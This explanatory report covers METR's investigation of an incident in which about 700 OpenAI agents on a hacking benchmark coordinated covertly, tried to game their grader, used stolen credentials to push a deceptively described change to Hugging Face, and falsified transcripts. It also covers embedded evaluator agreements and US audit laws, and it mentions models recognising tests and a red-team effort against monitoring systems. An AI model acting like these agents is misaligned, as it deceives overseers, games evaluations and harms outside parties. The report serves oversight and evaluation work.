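The analysis agents also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private project on Hugging Face and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had a second analysis agent review the case, and that agent suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change.

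METR found no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol lied in its analysis, but it could not rule this out.

This weakness matters most when the result is reassuring. In a summary of the work, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) states that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. That may be true, but an analyst that makes excuses for deception would tend to produce the same finding. An early search for deception also missed the falsified transcripts.

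A second reading by another company's model would have been useful, although different companies' models also share many errors. Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked whether METR had been allowed to use such a model. METR's report doesn't settle this, but METR does argue in it that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI, which is hard to dispute.

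### What METR concluded

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a flag from a target program. An estimated 30% to 40% of these tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found a way to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

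About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so they could have handed in the flags and received full marks.

OpenAI's agents tried to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly after information about the scoring, not the answers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

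The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. METR searched for agents that had thought about warning a person and found between three and six, none of which warned anyone.

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified entries. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique. The true number may be higher, because larger or more careful falsification would have been harder to spot.

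The counts of agents and messages are the strongest part of the report, because METR had nearly all the messages and tested how complete its transcripts were. METR's account of the agents' motives relies more on passages that GPT-5.6 Sol selected. METR calls all its answers preliminary.

### Who could change the report

Two months earlier, METR (2026) had published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a note on its independence. METR said in the note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the whole post because METR had received sensitive information.

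The August terms were somewhat better. METR could describe the scope and general terms of its work even if OpenAI objected. OpenAI could still redact anything else that was not already public, which covered almost everything METR had learned.

The private version of METR's report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some details of how the unreleased model had been trained and used.

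METR had one safeguard against misleading cuts, which was to state at the start of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text doesn't mention. METR said that OpenAI had not. Readers can't see what OpenAI removed, but they know that METR thinks its conclusions hold without it.

OpenAI also sent comments, and in response METR corrected errors and revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, METR admits that it was aware throughout of a risk that developers would stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. It says this awareness affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its substantive conclusions.

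This is unusually direct evidence that depending on a company for access can influence an evaluator even when it takes no fee. METR was also partly concerned for the public, because a harsher report could have led to fewer investigations. But readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

The report was independent in some respects, although one commenter on LessWrong argued that nobody should call it independent in any sense. METR chose its own methods, exposed the gap in OpenAI's first set of records, and published unfavorable findings. But its managerial independence was weak, because OpenAI controlled the dates, the records and the redactions, and had to agree to the questions.

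### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report was shorter than METR's but covered a longer period.

| | METR's report | OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 91 pages | 37 pages |
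| Period | Mostly 7 to 13 July | From before the attack to the days after it |
| Number of agents in the attack | About 700 | Not given |
| Agents' reasoning in their own words | Up to 30 passages | Almost none |
| Warning signs that OpenAI missed | Out of scope | Covered |
| OpenAI's response | Out of scope | Covered |

OpenAI itself disclosed the most embarrassing information about its management. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's report acknowledged that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments before they reached Hugging Face. This disclosure counts in OpenAI's favor, but no outsider had the authority to check whether the company had listed all the signs or explained them fairly.

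The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reports that OpenAI confirmed METR's figure of 700. That is reassuring, but METR had worked from OpenAI's records, so the confirmation is not a second independent count.

The reports also leave different impressions of the agents. OpenAI treats what happened partly as reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring instead of doing the task, and calls this a common problem in training and evaluations. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary, criticizes the company for treating its problem as mostly ordinary and quoting essentially none of the models' reasoning. METR's report is more useful for judging the agents' motives, even with OpenAI's limit on quotations.

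OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and Cotra used the same phrase in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

### The dismissals of October 2026

About five weeks after the two reports came out, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

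On 8 October the three posted a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI answered on X the next morning. It said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

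The researchers give a different account. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Korbak said OpenAI had told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details.

Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI systems. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He said he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

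In the letter, the three also warned that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

In its public statement, OpenAI did not identify the information, its recipients, or the policy each person had broken. It is therefore unclear whether METR received anything it shouldn't have, or whether Korbak's messages concerned the Hugging Face investigation or other work. Chan's report gives no separate explanation for Wang's dismissal. The public evidence doesn't show whether the three broke a reasonable rule or OpenAI used a minor breach to get rid of critics.

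The firings also came too late to affect what OpenAI's staff told METR in August. They didn't end the relationship either, since OpenAI chose METR in November as one of four evaluators to work inside the company.

### Why evaluators need insiders who can talk

METR's investigation relied heavily on OpenAI's employees. The team spoke in some depth with nine researchers, who explained how OpenAI had assembled the data. One helped METR check that almost 19 million entries outside its own data weren't messages between agents. Another told the team that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they were so ready to help one another. METR was allowed to report this possible explanation but not to investigate it further.

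Nobody had to volunteer that information. An employee who is afraid of being fired over a conversation with an evaluator can answer only what the evaluator asks, or send every question to the legal department. The developer would still be honoring its agreement, and the evaluator would still have its own funding and methods, but the evaluator would learn less. A developer's employment rules can therefore limit an evaluator's independence, even if the developer doesn't intend them to.

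Developers need rules about confidential information. A careless employee could reveal security weaknesses or another company's secrets, and an evaluator's good intentions wouldn't undo the damage. If OpenAI's account is correct, it had a legitimate reason to act. But other employees may become more cautious than the rules require, because the company hasn't said publicly what the three researchers did wrong. Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reports that the researchers warned of a "chilling" effect.

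OpenAI could reduce this problem by giving its staff written rules on what they may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows them. METR could then ask to see the rules before starting work and publish them with its findings.

METR traced a random sample of messages and discovered that it lacked most of the transcripts. It has no similar way to measure what employees decided not to mention, so those omissions are harder to detect than missing records.

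## Evaluators working inside AI companies

METR found the gap in OpenAI's records because its researchers were on site and could keep asking for more information. Outside evaluators have usually worked remotely through an API, which lets their programs send requests to the model, and have often gotten access only days or weeks before release.

An evaluator who tests only a finished model can't see how the developer trained it, what the developer's staff use it for, or whether the company's safeguards would catch it misbehaving. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

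Embedded assessments are an attempt to solve this problem. The evaluators work inside the developer, usually in its offices, and have nearly the same access as employees. They can examine internal systems, read documents and question staff. But they depend on the developer for their desks, computers and much of what they learn.

### What each level of access can show

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe access in terms of how much of the model evaluators can reach, how much the developer tells them and how long they have. The paper defines three levels:

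- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information. Evaluators send the model prompts and read its output.
- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information. Evaluators also get a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word.
- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information. Evaluators can examine all the model's internal calculations and train it further.

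Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a certain kind of server. These examples show what the evaluator could and could not conclude at each level.

| Level | Conclusion it could support | Conclusion it could not support |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model broke in on 3 of 100 attempts | The model can't do better than that |
| AL2 | In many failed attempts, the model gave the correct next step a high probability | Extra training would not make the model dangerous |
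| AL3 | A month of extra training on hacking raised its success rate only to 5% | The developer would notice if the model attacked the developer's own servers |

Developers sometimes make black-box access more useful by letting evaluators read the model's written reasoning, or by giving them a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. But evaluators also need time to find and fix faults in their own tests. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

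The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or when a release decision depends on the result. This is sensible, but somebody has to judge the size of the jump before the outside evaluation begins. If the developer does that alone, it can underestimate the jump and therefore how much access the evaluators need.

Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, which is a strong reason to give evaluators deeper access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a collaboration with AVERI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages in which o3 considered whether it was in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators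 with ordinary black-box access could not have run this experiment because they can't edit a model's reasoning.

Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal whether it suspects a test. Anthropic examined the internal calculations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken test recognition at a rate of 6.5%, while the model mentioned the possibility in writing at a rate of only 0.8%. These results support giving outsiders more access, which Apollo and AVERI both advocate.

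Even AL3 mainly concerns the model, so it wouldn't show an evaluator whether the company monitors every copy its staff are running, or whether anyone responds when a monitor raises an alarm. To find that out, the evaluator has to study the company as well.

### The Anthropic pilot and the September pledges

In March 2026 David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and contain its AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* counts this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to the systems and let him question its staff. According to METR (2026), he found several new weaknesses, but none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published risk report, and some have since been fixed.

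In the pilot, one person tested some of a company's defenses for three weeks. That can't establish that the other defenses work, but it did show that a developer could host an evaluator without disaster.

METR was also trying a less intrusive approach. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company instead of a single product, and planned to repeat the assessments periodically, whether or not a model was being released. The companies decided which private information METR could disclose.

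In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Both companies were privately asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once.

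Reuters relied on anonymous sources, but the disagreement they described is plausible. One source pointed out that to judge a model's risk, an evaluator may need information that the developer considers a trade secret. A new training method, for example, could be both commercially valuable and the reason a model has learned to deceive people.

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Six METR employees were working there with company equipment and internal tools, but Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

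METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR stated its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

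METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. To judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, however, readers mostly had to trust METR's reading of evidence they couldn't see.

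### The terms OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents them as pilots.

Each organization is examining something different. Apollo is testing four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that demanding tests don't bring out such behavior, that models haven't attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce is checking whether OpenAI's own tests can detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game the scoring. Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training.

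Specific claims like Apollo's are useful because evidence can prove them wrong. But none of the four assignments centers on how OpenAI's managers respond to warnings, even though the company admitted missing several before the Hugging Face attack.

Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its 2026 paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

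*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with public reports at least every three months. A visit with a fixed end date can miss changes that the developer makes the following week.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail on evaluators' access. Its team can use a handful of OpenAI models, including at least one that normally only OpenAI's staff can use, and can read the models' raw reasoning. It can also examine selected internal tests and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. Transluce has to ask for anything else, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

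OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Similarly, governments must consent to each nuclear inspector whom the International Atomic Energy Agency assigns to them, partly to protect industrial secrets. A company could still misuse its right of approval to keep out its toughest critics.

**Redaction.** Under Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. This limit is hard to enforce because an embarrassing finding will often contain confidential details. For instance, if an evaluator finds that a monitor fails on a certain kind of task, OpenAI could reasonably want to hide how the monitor works, and the finding might make little sense without that explanation.

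Transluce can appeal disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly. The committee will receive Transluce's full report without redactions, so people outside the company's management can compare it with the public version.

Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is probably the most damaging restriction in its agreement. Evaluators wanted to work inside developers largely because they couldn't otherwise see unreleased models in use, and an unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found the same behavior in an internal model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

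Apollo can't publish information based on what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for two days, Apollo could publish this only if it found the gap in the system's records or OpenAI formally confirmed it.

This rule protects readers from one employee's mistake or exaggeration, but it also gives OpenAI the most control over facts that nobody wrote down, which are often the reason to interview people.

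If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. It can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights.

A note about missing evidence is better than silence, but readers can't tell from it whether the evidence is alarming, because a lawyer might refuse to confirm even a harmless remark out of caution. Readers could judge a refusal better if evaluators reported how many confirmations they requested and how many the developer refused, since one refusal in 50 requests would mean something different from 30 refusals.

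OpenAI's rules also include a waiting period before some findings become public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company had asked outside assessors for time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that a hacker could exploit, but it makes less sense for a finding about a model's honesty, which users would want to know at once.

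### Whether this is employee-like access

Transluce says that its access "is not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. By that account, at least one of the four agreements falls short of what Altman promised.

Critics told NPR that the program's limits on talking to staff were a serious weakness. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to speak with employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that OpenAI has approved a list of employees for Apollo to talk to. If someone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

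An employee who isn't on the list therefore can't raise a concern with Apollo in confidence. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It said evaluators could ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving them deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

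The November agreements go well beyond OpenAI's earlier arrangements with outsiders. METR's August investigation used three people for six days, or 18 person-days, while Apollo's pilot uses six people for about 87 working days, or more than 500 person-days. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, even the terms of the agreement were confidential. Now evaluators can publish many of their terms, including unflattering ones, so readers can see the agreements' limits.

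Anthropic's agreement with METR is a more demanding comparison because Anthropic describes METR's access as employee-like. But METR's November report shows that broad access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. An evaluator with narrower access but a stronger right to publish might tell readers more.

Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that the company had not kept Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling its commitments under a voluntary accord with the White House, and he noted that the company didn't mention the promise. His assessment seems fair, though the pilots could still find important problems and OpenAI could widen the access later.

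Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the agreements, warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers ignored the findings. The public terms deal mostly with access and publication. They give evaluators no power to delay a model, so OpenAI could accept every finding without changing anything.

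### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reason to worry that an outside evaluator might leak a training method, or that a thief might steal the evaluator's password and use it to access the model.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort these dangers into a grid. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research institute, published the work. One side of the grid lists six kinds of access, from sending a model prompts to reaching its internals, its training data and the computers it runs on. The other lists seven risks:

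- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- tampering with the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- theft of login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

The paper rates the severity of each combination of access and risk, then suggests protections and states whether the developer, the evaluator or both should provide them.

A developer could use the grid to give an evaluator only the access it needs. If the main concern is that an account might stay open after a test, the developer can set the account to expire instead of limiting what the evaluator sees during the test. The ratings are less certain because they come from workshops and consultations with experts, not from counts of past leaks. Google, which develops frontier models, also supported the project.

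In March 2026, attackers stole a key that the evaluator METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterward.

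In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of hacking tests. OpenAI attributed the incidents to how the tests were set up and controlled, combined with the models' growing abilities. Developers have had similar failures in their own tests, but an outside evaluator still needs strong containment of its own before it can safely test a model with reduced safeguards.

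Working inside the developer reduces some of these risks. Evaluators can use the company's computers, so the company doesn't have to send passwords or sensitive files over the internet. The company can also record what they open and check what they take out. Similarly, European banks have to give inspectors a lockable room, and the inspectors get read-only access to the bank's systems.

However, trade secrets are at greater risk when evaluators work inside the company, where they might overhear engineers discussing the next model, than when they only send prompts to a model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests keeping evaluators physically away from unrelated work, which protects secrets but also makes it harder to notice a problem outside the original assignment.

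Developers face legal risks as well. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach, and a court could order the disclosure of an AI evaluator's notes in the same way. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing to let evaluators in.

The paper mentions a contract clause that would let developers withdraw before an evaluator publishes its findings. That would be a poor solution, because developers could withdraw whenever they expected unfavorable results, much as drug companies left failed trials unpublished.

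### Time and scarce experts

Hosting evaluators takes time from a developer's engineers, lawyers and security staff, who have to vet the visitors, set up equipment, agree on terms and answer questions. Longer evaluations can also interfere with a release schedule.

Much of that work is the same as preparing for a new employee, and not doing it can be expensive too. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident temporarily slowed its model development and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Preventing one such incident could justify a great deal of staff time, though nobody has shown that an embedded assessment would have prevented that one.

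The staff time is probably harder for evaluators to spare, because few people can do this work. The six Apollo employees inside OpenAI can't spend those four months testing other developers' models. If embedded assessments become more common and the number of qualified staff doesn't grow, evaluators may have to do less research and fewer pre-release tests.

Rules about conflicts of interest make the shortage worse. OpenAI's terms include cooling-off periods, which make people wait before taking certain jobs or assignments. Suppose four developers each want a team of six evaluators all year:

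*4 × 6 = 24 evaluators*

Now suppose each evaluator has to leave after a year, and then wait another year before working inside a competitor. At any time, half of them would be waiting:

*24 working inside developers + 24 waiting = 48 evaluators*

The people waiting could do other useful work, but the field would need twice as many people with the right skills. The field could avoid this by leaving each team with the same developer for years, but the evaluators might then grow too close to the company.

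### Staying detached

Government inspectors have faced this problem for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants full time, but has long limited each to seven years at the same plant to keep them objective. Under US law, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Senior auditors must also wait a year before taking a senior financial job at a client.

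These rules are evidence that governments expect closeness to weaken an inspector's judgment. They don't show how often that happens or whether inspectors would find more problems if they stayed further away. Governments have kept inspectors on site anyway, presumably because they think the information inspectors get there is worth the risk.

Waiting periods for bank examiners and auditors are meant to stop them from going easy on a company in the hope of a job there. A ban on joining an AI developer's competitor instead protects the developer's secrets, and could even make a job at the developer more attractive by ruling out alternatives. To protect an evaluator's judgment, the waiting period has to cover jobs at the developer itself.

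AI evaluators are also in a weaker position than nuclear or bank inspectors. A nuclear plant can't remove its inspectors for writing a harsh report, because the law gives them the right to be there. OpenAI and Anthropic invited their evaluators and can decline to invite them again. These evaluators face pressure from working closely with a company, but they lack the legal authority that helps government inspectors resist it.

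Evaluators can lose their detachment even in pilots as short as the current ones, so limiting how long they stay will not solve the whole problem. METR's team admitted that concern about future access had affected its judgment calls after only six days at OpenAI. In the experiment on forensic experts, about 15 minutes with a lawyer was enough to shift their scores.

Evaluators could also divide the work between two groups. One group would work inside the developer, gather evidence and question staff. A second group, with no personal ties to those employees, would decide what the evidence shows and write the conclusions. This would keep most of the benefits of working inside the company while making personal ties less likely to influence the conclusions. But the second group would also need to see the confidential evidence, so the developer would have to trust more people with its secrets.

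## Rules and proposals on who picks and pays AI evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the evaluators now working in their offices, but governments have begun writing rules for outside checks. Several American laws and bills rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or approves to assess AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues list the main laws and bills as of October 2026.

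| Measure | Status | Must developers get an outside check? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | No, the pilot program is voluntary |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | No, the state will only study IVOs |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | No, IVOs could apply for a voluntary license |
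| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Yes, every six months |

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York had passed a similar requirement in its RAISE Act but dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

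In Illinois, the developer picks and pays the auditor. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". The developer also may not "condition any payment or the amount of any payment on the results". Lawmakers kept both rules, according to two law firms' summaries, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

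The ban on financial interests would probably stop Anthropic from hiring Goodfire, in which it has invested, but it wouldn't stop OpenAI from doing so, because the ban covers only the auditor and its client. The Senate's version also sets no limit on how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer, or on how many years an auditor can work for the same developer. Auditors have to report their staff's conflicts of interest but don't have to remove staff who have them from the audit.

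The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has obeyed the law, which largely means whether it wrote, published and followed its own plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. In NASA's terms, the audit is verification against a specification that the developer wrote itself. The auditor doesn't have to test a model, and a developer that set its danger thresholds too high could pass by following its plan carefully.

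Under the Senate's version, the auditor can examine all the materials it reasonably needs, without redactions, although the developer can make it read them on site and forbid it to take notes. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. In the Senate's version, state officials also receive only the redacted copy, so a developer could keep the full report from everyone except the auditor.

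Gujarat's old audit system also let polluting plants choose and pay their auditors, and the audits were nearly worthless. Illinois might get a better result because the lead auditor has to sign a report that the public can read in part, and the developer breaks the law if it makes a materially false statement about whether it follows its plan. But these protections help only if somebody notices that a report is wrong, and Illinois has no equivalent of the engineering colleges that remeasured the smoke in Gujarat.

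### What happened to California's SB 813

California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported the signing the next day. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law and AI has republished, incorrectly says that the bill failed.

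The essay predates the signing, and the version it describes did fail. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces the changes. Under an early version, the state attorney general would have approved private organizations to certify AI models. In lawsuits over harm from a certified model, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Lawmakers removed that presumption. On 24 August they also removed a planned state commission and a requirement that the state develop minimum safety standards, according to a letter from the Business Software Alliance, an industry group.

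The remaining law requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for approving IVOs by 1 January 2028, but it doesn't require anyone to hire one. An IVO "may accept payment from a party being assessed at reasonable market rates" as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, but it must have "no operational or management dependence" on that party.

That phrase doesn't mention financial dependence. The agency has to consider whether an IVO keeps its financial relationships from affecting its judgment, but the law sets no limit on those relationships. An IVO could apparently get all its income from one developer and still qualify, unless the agency writes a stricter rule. The agency must take advice from working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will have some influence over who can check them.

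Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant funding changes. The law doesn't require it to publish its assessments of particular models. A developer that gets sued can still cite an audit, which the law makes "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. From 2029, only auditors on a state register will be allowed to assess whether an AI company's internal controls meet state law. The Business Software Alliance opposed both bills, arguing that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported both.

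### Connecticut, Europe and the evaluators' own standard

Connecticut's pilot is the closest thing to a working IVO system. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026), the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and a policy institute will evaluate the program and make recommendations. The state sets the risk standards. A company's main reason to take part is that, if it passes, it can use the result as supporting evidence in a lawsuit against it. AI Frontiers says companies would typically select and pay the IVO under such frameworks.

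With five IVOs assessing similar companies, the pilot could produce evidence on whether companies shop for lenient evaluators. If one IVO passed nearly everyone and attracted most customers, the state would have good reason to recheck its work. To see this pattern, the state would need to collect every result, including those from companies that failed and then tried a different IVO.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As Tech Policy Press notes, the code sets out when a developer needs an independent assessment. Under Appendix 3.5, developers that sign must test a model themselves and also have qualified outside evaluators assess it. The developer appoints these evaluators, but doesn't have to if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or safer, or if the developer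 has searched early and still can't find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter a lot because few organizations can do this work.

Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, and publication. SecureBio, which helped write it, presents its own rules as an example. Under those rules, developers may pay SecureBio, but never for a particular result, and SecureBio controls its methods and reports. SecureBio also asks for a version of the model without safety training or filters, and it must disclose in its report if its access was inadequate.

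The developer sees SecureBio's report before publication and can flag confidential business information for removal. But SecureBio says developers "have no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". If SecureBio removes something, it tells readers whether the removal materially affects its conclusions. SecureBio usually publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that the developer can't present a finding out of context.

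These terms protect managerial independence better than anything in the Illinois or California laws. But a developer that dislikes AEF-1 can hire an evaluator who hasn't adopted it. Bak-Coleman's criticism, that an evaluator could meet the standard while considering a job at the company being evaluated, also applies to the Illinois law, at least in the Senate's version.

### Congress and the White House accord

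The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire IVOs licensed through the US Commerce Department. The IVOs would check every six months whether each developer was controlling catastrophic risks. An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. Lawsuits would therefore have done little to deter carelessness, so the government would have needed to supervise IVOs closely.

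The FRONTIER Act was not law as of 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Its sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, has revised it, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Neither proposal would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits could go ahead.

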